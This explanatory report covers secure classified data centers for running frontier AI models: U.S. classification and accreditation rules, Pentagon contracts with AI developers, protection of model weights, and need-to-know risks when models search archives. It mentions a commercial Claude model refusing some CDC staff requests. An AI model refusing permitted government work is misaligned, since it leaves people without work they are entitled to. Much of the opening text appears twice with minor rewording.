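# Sovereign high-security data centers for national-security AI, and the contracts they need with AI developers

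## What these data centers are for and who has to agree

A sovereign high-security data center for national-security AI is a computing facility where defense and intelligence agencies run advanced AI models on classified information. "Sovereign" means that the state that hosts and uses the facility can keep it running, inspect it and direct it without the consent of a foreign government or company. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, rather than governments, generally train the most capable models. A government that wants to use those models for secret work therefore needs a site secure enough to hold them and a contract with one of these frontier developers.

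A developer supplies a model as a set of files. The files contain the model weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference. Agencies mostly need inference, since the developer has already done the training.

A member of the public who asks a commercial chatbot a question is also using inference. The question travels over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the answer comes back the same way. The developer's own software may examine the text in transit. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).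 Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from that ruling, which was issued in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon.

Secret documents cannot take that route. The United States classifies information as Secret if its disclosure could do "serious" damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has a parallel scale for cloud systems. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, Level 6 covers Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Classified systems typically sit behind an air gap, meaning that no network connects them to the outside. An analyst who pasted an intelligence report into a commercial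 chatbot would be moving it across that gap onto machines without accreditation, the government's formal decision that a system may hold such material. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges more generally that many governments and businesses hold sensitive data that they "cannot send to closed model vendors", meaning developers who don't release their models' weights.

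So the data has to stay where it is, and the developer has to deliver a copy of the weights for installation inside the classified network. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that Claude runs for the Pentagon in an air-gapped system without remote access, according to a forum post on the case, *When the court said Orwellian*. The copy is often a special version of the model. Ordinary commercial models can fit government work badly even where nothing is secret. In 2025, for example, a commercial Claude model refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

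### What agencies do with the models

The best documented case is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data-analysis company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Commanders use it for command and control, for following events on the battlefield and for combining intelligence from many sources, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of Maven. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that U.S. Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,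 Contracts Reveal*.

Intelligence analysis is the use that officials and developers name most often. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) advertised models that refuse less often when given classified material, know more of the languages and dialects important to intelligence work, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It also listed strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment as uses. This is a vendor's account of what customers "may choose" to do, so it is weaker evidence than the reporting on Maven. The Pentagon did not name the missions when it hired four developers in 2025, although it had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

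Cyber defense became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. The company extended access to government partners. According to news reports that the District Court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. It is unclear from those reports whether Mythos runs on classified networks.

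Most military users of AI don't need these data centers. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, within five months of its launch. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that even for this platform, an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it.

### From one supplier to eight, 2024 to 2026

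U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Palantir prepared to offer it on an Impact Level 6 system hosted by Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, also through partners' platforms. Claude Gov can work in Top Secret settings, according to a person familiar with the product cited in Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

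Two decisions in July 2025 turned a single deployment into a policy. On July 14 the Pentagon announced prototype contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On July 23 the White House published the AI Action Plan, which contains a short passage on high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The plan argues that because AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence data and may become vastly more capable, agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. The data centers that run it must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

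The U.S. federal government recommended two actions. The first is for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the standards institute NIST to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The second is to get agencies to adopt classified computing environments that can carry large AI workloads. The passage containing these recommendations sets no deadline, budget or number of sites, and it does not specify whether the state or a company should own the buildings. It defines the goal by the attacker a facility must withstand, so the people writing the standards must work out what walls, chips and staff that requires.

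The agreements for classified networks came between February and May 2026. OpenAI's amended contract is dated February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on use, and deals with Google and xAI followed. On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that others were still finalizing details, and the department gave no dates or sums. The companies play different roles, and a working deployment needs more than one of them. OpenAI makes models, Oracle mainly rents out computing, Nvidia sells chips,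 and Google and Microsoft do several of these things.

### Three parties, and what each has to fear

Any such deployment involves a hosting state, a frontier developer and an operator, which runs the facility day to day. The operator may be a state agency, a cloud company or a defense contractor. When Claude ran inside Maven, the hosting state was the United States, the developer was Anthropic, and Palantir and its cloud host did most of the operator's work.

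The state fears both leaks and losing the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, expressed the second fear in March 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The court found nothing to support this. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over. The models are static, so a newer one has to replace the old one whole, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

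Losing supply therefore seems to mean keeping a model that nobody replaces while rivals' models improve, or being forced into a laborious change of supplier, more than having the developer shut the model off remotely. The Pentagon has already been through a change of supplier. A memorandum of March 5, 2026 gave its components until September 1, 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month; the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The circumstances were fairly favorable, since the state chose the timing, other American developers were ready to step in, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered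 to help with the handover. A cutoff that the state had not chosen could go much worse, and more so as dependence deepens. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The developer fears theft because weights that cost a fortune to train fit on portable storage, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that rising training costs and a growing American lead give hostile states more and more reason to try. The developer also fears misuse, and isolation makes misuse harder for it to detect or stop. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but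 the company has no access to the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The court called Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what the customer agrees not to do, "a purely contractual limit". Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in a U.S. airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

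The operator must provide the state with an accredited system and security tests, and it must also safeguard the developer's weights and comply with its usage policy. In the American case, Palantir and the other platform partners had agreed to that policy because the Pentagon got Claude through them. Duties to the state and the developer can conflict, as they did on February 27, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every company that does business with the military to cease all commercial activity with Anthropic. The court later held the order unlawful, but while it stood, a contractor could not both obey it and keep its agreements with Anthropic.

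### Two things to protect

Such a facility must keep the state's data from getting out and the developer's model weights from being stolen. Many measures, such as guards and air gaps, help with both, but a developer should not assume that a building fit for Top Secret papers is also fit for its weights.

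## What these data centers are for and who has to agree

A sovereign high-security data center for national-security AI is a computing facility where defense and intelligence agencies run advanced AI models on classified information. "Sovereign" means that the hosting state, where the facility stands and whose agencies use it, can keep it running, inspect it and direct it without the consent of a foreign government or company. The most capable models are generally trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI rather than by governments, so a government that wants to use them for classified work needs a site secure enough to hold them and a contract with one of these frontier developers.

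A developer supplies files containing the model weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference. Agencies mostly need inference, since the developer has already done the training.

A member of the public who asks a commercial chatbot a question is also using inference, on someone else's machines. The question travels over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the answer travels back. The developer's software may examine the text on the way. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.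 Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from that order, a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon.

That route is closed to secret documents. The United States classifies information as Secret if its disclosure could do "serious" damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has a parallel scale for cloud systems. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 covers Secret data, while Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Classified systems are typically air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside. An analyst who pasted an intelligence report into a commercial chatbot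 would be moving it across that gap to machines without accreditation, the government's formal decision that a system may hold such material. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that many governments and businesses hold sensitive data that they "cannot send to closed model vendors", meaning developers who don't release their model weights.

So the data stays inside the classified network, and the developer has to deliver a copy of the weights for installation there. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that Claude runs for the Pentagon in an air-gapped system without remote access, according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a forum post on the case. The copy is often a special version, because an ordinary commercial model can be a poor fit for government work even when nothing is secret. The District Court noted that a commercial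 Claude model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

### What agencies do with the models

The best documented case is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data-analysis company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Commanders use it for command and control, following events on the battlefield and combining intelligence from many sources, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A Pentagon official said at a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of Maven. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that U.S. Central Command had also used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification",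 according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Intelligence analysis is the use that officials and developers name most readily. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) advertises models that refuse less often when given classified material, know more of the languages and dialects important to intelligence work, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It also lists strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment as uses. This is a vendor's account of what customers "may choose" to do, so it is weaker evidence than the reporting on Maven. The Pentagon did not name the missions when it hired four developers in 2025, though it had said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of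 AI*, 2025).

Cyber defense became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a program to use Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, for defense. The company extended access to government partners, and according to news reports cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. It is unclear from those accounts whether Mythos runs on classified networks.

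Most military users of AI don't need these data centers. The War Department announced in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, in the platform's first five months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for this platform, an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it.

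### From one supplier to eight, 2024 to 2026

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Palantir was preparing to offer it on an Impact Level 6 system running on Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, again through partners' platforms. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the product who said Claude Gov can work in Top Secret settings.

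Two decisions in July 2025 turned a single deployment into a policy. On July 14 the Pentagon announced prototype contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On July 23 the White House published the AI Action Plan, which contains a short passage on high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The AI Action Plan argues that AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence data and may become vastly more capable, so agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. The data centers that run it must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

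The U.S. federal government recommended two actions toward this goal. The first was for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the standards institute NIST to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The second was to get agencies to adopt classified computing environments that can handle large AI workloads. The passage sets no deadline, budget or number of sites, and it does not specify whether the state or a company should own the buildings. It also defines the goal by the attacker a facility must withstand, so whoever writes the standards still has to work out what walls, chips and staff a facility needs to withstand that attacker.

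The agreements for classified networks came between February and May 2026. The amended OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained is dated February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on use, and deals with Google and xAI followed. On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Others were still finalizing details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, and the department did not give dates or sums. The companies do different kinds of work, and a working deployment usually needs more than one of them. OpenAI makes models, Oracle mainly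 rents out computing, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Google and Microsoft do several of these things.

### Three parties, and what each has to fear

Any such deployment involves a hosting state, a frontier developer and an operator, which runs the facility from day to day. The operator may be a state agency, a cloud company or a defense contractor. When Claude ran inside Maven, the hosting state was the United States, the developer was Anthropic, and Palantir and its cloud host did much of the operator's work.

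Besides leaks, the state fears losing the model. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The District Court found nothing in the record to support this. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over a model it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The models are static, so an update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

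Losing supply therefore seems more likely to mean keeping a model that nobody replaces while rivals' models improve, or a forced and laborious change of supplier, than having the developer switch the model off. The Pentagon has been through such a change of supplier. A memorandum of March 5, 2026 gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael said that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month; the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also called sole reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the quarrel, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This change was fairly easy because the state chose the moment, other American developers were ready to step in, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.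 A cutoff that the state had not chosen could go much worse, especially as dependence deepens. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

The developer fears that someone will steal its model's weights. They are very expensive to train but fit on portable storage, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that rising training costs and a growing American lead give hostile states increasing reason to steal them.

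The developer also fears misuse, which isolation makes harder for it to detect. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but the company has no access to the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The court called Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what the customer agrees not to do, "a purely contractual limit". When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the U.S. military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

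The operator must provide the state with an accredited system and security tests. It must also protect the developer's model weights and follow the developer's usage policy, which the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to in the American case. These duties to the state and the developer can conflict. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every company that does business with the military to cease all commercial activity with Anthropic. The court later held the order unlawful, but while it was in effect, a contractor could hardly obey it in full and keep its agreements with Anthropic.

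### Two things to protect

These data centers must protect both the state's data and the developer's model weights from theft. Guards and air gaps help with both, but a building secure enough for Top Secret papers is not necessarily secure enough for weights. Accreditors judge whether a system keeps government information safe, whereas the weights belong to a company, and the people best placed to copy them may be the cleared staff whom the state trusts. A state secret may exist only on classified networks, but a developer that sells the same model commercially also keeps copies of the weights in ordinary data centers, so a thief can target whichever copy is least protected.

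Protecting the model's weights can expose the state's data, and vice versa. A developer worried about theft or misuse would like logs, inspections and some view of the traffic, but any of these could leak the state's data. The state wants to test the model closely and perhaps adapt it, and every engineer given that access is one more person who might steal the weights.

A hosting state has to show that its security safeguards cover the model weights as well as the secrets, and that it can bring in new models without opening the air gap. Sovereignty depends on who outside its borders could shut the facility down or leave it outdated by withholding chips, maintenance, licenses or the next model. Contracts have to settle which uses the developer allows, who has custody of the weights, and how long supply continues after a dispute, because engineering can't settle these questions.

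The United States can settle much of this at home, and it has some power to compel developers if it wishes. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Other states cannot compel an American firm in this way. Vivek Chilukuri, also writing for CNAS, observed that foreign governments were anxious about depending on U.S. cloud providers and expected this anxiety to extend to AI. Some are buying American systems anyway. Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026.

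## How a facility is approved to hold classified information

In the United States, approval of a classified data center is divided among several offices. One agency clears the company, an official elsewhere accredits the rooms, and a different official accepts the risk of running the computers inside them. Suppose a cloud company that has never done classified work wants to convert a hall in a data center it owns in Virginia, so that an intelligence agency can run a frontier model there on Top Secret reports. It also wants to fit out a smaller room where the military can use the same model on Secret data. In a real project of this kind, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside accredited data centers, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

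The company needs at least six decisions, and most of them can proceed in parallel:

| Decision | Who makes it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance for the company, including a check of its foreign ties | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | 18 months for Anthropic |
| Clearances for staff | DCSA, for most defense contractors | Roughly eight months on average for Top Secret in early 2025 |
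| Accreditation of the Top Secret hall | The accrediting official of an intelligence agency | As long as design and construction, often more than a year |
| Protection against leaking signals | The same official, on the advice of a government-certified specialist | Part of the design review |
| Authorization of the cloud service for military use | Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | Usually many months |
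| Authorization to operate the finished system | The authorizing official of the agency that uses it | Usually months, with renewal commonly due within three years |

Secrets can come in only once every approval for that room is in place, so the slowest one sets the opening date.

### The company, its owners and its staff

A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular contract that requires access to classified information. DCSA then vets the company under the National Industrial Security Program, the federal rules for contractors that handle such information. The company must sign a security agreement, appoint a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, and get its top executives cleared. Despite its name, a facility clearance belongs to the company as a legal entity. Storing classified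 material at a particular address requires a further approval.

DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's limits on military use were already in force, and the Pentagon did not then regard them as a security risk. This is one company's experience, and a firm with simpler ownership might be cleared faster. Still, a developer may release several generations of models during an 18-month wait.

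DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company has to declare any foreign holding of 5% or more of its shares, along with foreign directors, debts and income. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. If the investor has a minority stake and no board seat, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to sign a special security agreement, which keeps its representatives away from classified information, or hand its voting rights to government-approved American proxies. Frontier developers have to take this seriously because they raise money worldwide. The Qatar Investment Authority, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and xAI.

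The next step is to clear the people who will work there. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out many of the researchers and engineers who know these models best. People who will work in the Top Secret hall may also need approval for "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that agencies restrict further because of how they obtained it.

Commercial AI data centers, which hold a developer's commercial copies of its weights, are very different. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that no federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people with access to them. Cloud services that host federal systems do, however, have their own rules.

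### The building

The Top Secret hall has to become a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, and a long technical specification set the requirements. Before any work starts, the company and its sponsor must submit a construction security plan covering the design, the materials and who may work on the site, and the accrediting official must approve it. For many defense contractors, that official works at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

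A SCIF has a continuous perimeter of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing, alarms and controlled doors. Any vent or duct larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a dinner plate, needs bars to keep people from crawling through. A data hall counts as open storage because its servers can't be locked in safes every night the way an office's papers can. The specification therefore requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the site has other layers of protection around it, and within five if it doesn't. When the work is done, the official checks the hall against the approved plan and signs the accreditation. Other intelligence agencies are supposed to accept the accreditation unless it came with waivers. The Secret room faces lighter rules and doesn't have to be a SCIF.

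Walls and guards do little to stop signals from leaking out of a building. Working electronics give off faint radio waves and leave traces on power lines and pipes, and a nearby listener may be able to reconstruct data from them. The government's standards for preventing this are called TEMPEST. A certified specialist reviews the equipment, the building and the surrounding land, then advises on countermeasures. Distance is often the cheapest one. If the agency controls enough ground around the hall, a listener can't get close enough to pick anything up, and the specialist may ask for little shielding. This favors large, isolated sites over a shared building in a business park. Military bases have such land, and Congress has started to legislate for data centers there. Section 1531 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defense policy law, requires the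 Pentagon to plan for their energy needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Where builders can't rely on distance, they use shielding, filters on the power supply, and separation between "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, and "black" equipment, which doesn't. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a private draft standard for protecting model weights, borrows this red and black zoning and much else from Directive 705. A National Security Agency (NSA) specification for shielded enclosures calls for weakening signals by about 100 decibels over much of the radio spectrum, to about one ten-billionth of their original power.

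AI hardware makes this harder. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws around 120 kilowatts, perhaps ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling. Every coolant pipe makes a hole in the shield. The standard solution is to run the pipe through a metal tube too narrow for radio waves to travel along. An air-filled round tube one centimeter wide blocks frequencies below about 17.6 gigahertz. Well below that limit, a signal loses some 32 decibels per centimeter, so a tube three or four centimeters long is enough. Filling the tube with water lowers the limit to about 2 gigahertz, because radio waves travel roughly nine times slower in water than in air. Water absorbs some of the higher frequencies, but the designer may still need many thin tubes instead of one thick pipe. Metal pipes can also carry signals out of the building, so the specialist may ask for an insulating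 section where the pipes cross the perimeter.

Searching the racks for hidden devices is also harder, because they contain thousands of cables, and a security team can't open the sealed cooling plates without stopping the machine and perhaps damaging it. The American Security Project warns that power units, cooling controllers and building management systems come from a few vendors with opaque supply chains. American companies also regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers. A buyer could insist on other suppliers, but that would take more money and time, and the buyer would still have to trust those suppliers' own suppliers.

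The hall also has to exchange data with analysts elsewhere. Within a secure site, data can travel unencrypted through cables in protected conduits. Data leaving the site is encrypted either by NSA-certified devices or with two layers of commercial encryption under the Commercial Solutions for Classified program. The layers should differ enough that one flaw does not break both. A committee amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, would require the Pentagon to submit a plan to modernize that program. The encrypted traffic may travel over ordinary commercial fiber, so an "air-gapped" network can share physical lines with public networks even though outsiders cannot join it.

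### The computer system

Even in an accredited room, a computer system can't process secret information until a government official has reviewed the risks and signed an authorization to operate. The agency first rates the system under CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems. It gives separate ratings of low, moderate or high for confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping the system running). The model in the Virginia hall would rate high on confidentiality, but might rate only moderate on availability if analysts could manage without it for a few hours. A system that helps choose targets in wartime would probably rate high on all three.

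The ratings determine which safeguards the system needs from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of more than a thousand controls and enhancements. These safeguards include giving each user only the access their job requires, logging what administrators do, and checking that software comes from an approved source. Independent assessors test the controls and report any weaknesses. The authorizing official can then accept the remaining risk, accept it with conditions, or refuse. This official works for the agency that will use the system, and so has a reason to want it.

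Cloud services have an extra layer of approval. To avoid repeated work, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets one agency reuse another's security assessment of a cloud service. Its top level, High, covers the most sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon adds its own requirements through the Impact Levels. DISA grants a provisional authorization at each level, and the official authorizing a particular system can build on it. For Level 6, the company's Secret room needs staff with Secret clearances and equipment separate from the company's commercial cloud. DISA's levels don't apply to intelligence agencies, which authorize their own systems under a separate directive.

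According to the District Court, Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. For Secret work, Claude depended on authorizations that Palantir and Amazon held for the platform it ran on. Relying on another company's authorizations can save a developer years, but the developer gives up some control because the other company's system determines how the model runs and who administers it.

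The authorization process has a reputation for slowness and paperwork, and officials keep trying to shorten it. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its procedure, with more automation and continuous monitoring. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days from June 2026 to revise their purchasing so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. A House Armed Services subcommittee's text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill lists an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". These efforts are aimed mainly at paperwork and software, so they won't speed up construction or make background investigations much shorter.

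### Britain, France and approvals across borders

Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. It abolished its CONFIDENTIAL tier in 2014, while the United States still has one. A British contractor that holds SECRET material on its own premises needs a facility security clearance and, as in the United States, a sponsor. The main difference is in how computer systems are approved. Since 2023 the Ministry of Defence has been replacing accreditation, in which an accreditor reviewed and approved a system, with an approach it calls Secure by Design. The senior official responsible for a program now has to manage its security risks from the first design until the system goes out of service, with specialists checking along the way. This suits AI systems that change often, because approval no longer depends so heavily on a review at one point in time. The drawback is that the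 same official is responsible for both the schedule and the security risks.

France has used two classification levels, *Secret* and *Très Secret*, since it reformed its rules in 2021. A ministry can also mark material *Spécial France*, which bars all foreigners from seeing it, even allies. This marking would trouble an American developer most, since its non-French engineers could not access a system that held such data, even to repair the developer's own model. Before a system goes into service, it needs an approval called *homologation*, in which a designated authority formally declares that it understands the risks and accepts those that remain. This closely resembles an American authorization to operate.

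Governments partly recognize each other's security approvals. Under bilateral security agreements, a government can ask its partner to confirm that a company or an employee holds a clearance, and rely on the answer without repeating the investigation. NATO similarly relies on its members' national security authorities to vet the firms on their own territory. But such an assurance doesn't authorize a particular computer system or give anyone the right to see another state's secrets. If the company in Virginia built a second hall in England for British intelligence, it could present its American clearance as evidence of good character. It would still need British approval for the building and the system, and American permission to hold US intelligence there.

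The agreements protect classified government information. A commercial model's weights are usually not classified, so the agreements don't cover them unless a government chooses to extend protection to them. A developer that sends its weights to an allied state has to get protections for them written into a contract or an export license.

### Need-to-know and what the model has learned

A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets at a given level, but they also need a job-related reason to see a particular file, a requirement officials call need-to-know. Agencies enforce this by splitting information into compartments and restricting who can open each folder, partly so that a single spy can't take everything.

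A model that searches the whole archive can bypass these access controls without any break-in. Suppose an analyst who follows North Korean shipping asks it why traffic at a certain port has dropped. The best answer is in a report from a human source, in a compartment the analyst has never heard of. If the model runs under its own account with access to all the files, it can include the secret in a summary, and the analyst can learn it without ever opening the restricted folder.

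The obvious remedy is to give the model only the files that the person asking can open. This works reasonably well for documents that the system fetches when someone asks a question, but a system that keeps notes between sessions could include one user's secrets in another user's answer. The remedy also depends on accurate permissions, and archives built up over decades tend to have folders that far too many people can open. This mattered less before AI, because nobody had time to read everything they could open.

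Even an AI agent with correct permissions can produce classified information by combining what it reads. Under Executive Order 13526, the main US rule on classification, several unclassified facts can become classified when combined if together they reveal something new. An agent working through a few hundred reports combines facts constantly. Its summary could need a higher classification than anything it read, and an analyst who sees only the summary may not notice.

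A language model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, on classified documents can memorize parts of them and repeat them when someone prompts it in the right way. Under the executive order, anyone who restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", must carry over its classification. The 2009 order doesn't mention model weights, but the cautious reading is that weights fine-tuned on Top Secret reports are themselves Top Secret. Nobody can yet show reliably that a model has retained nothing from a given document, so an official would find it hard to defend a lower classification.

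The agency can't send the fine-tuned model back to the developer for repair, or move it to a neighboring room approved only for Secret information. If the developer releases a better base model, the agency has to repeat the fine-tuning inside the SCIF. Fine-tuning also weakens need-to-know controls, because everyone who uses the model has some access to what it learned, regardless of their permissions on the original files. An agency can reduce these problems by keeping what it adds in a small separate file, called an adapter, and loading it only for users with the right access. It can also skip fine-tuning and let the model look up information instead, which is probably better wherever it performs well enough.

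Meanwhile, a White House memorandum gave agencies 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that are "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks. It also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. That policy would be a natural place to decide how to mark fine-tuned weights, since an exchange can hardly work if each agency classifies them differently.

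### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Pentagon rules kept foreigners from handling such data directly, so the engineers described each repair to "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. Some escorts earned little more than the minimum wage, and many knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised and couldn't tell whether a command was harmful.

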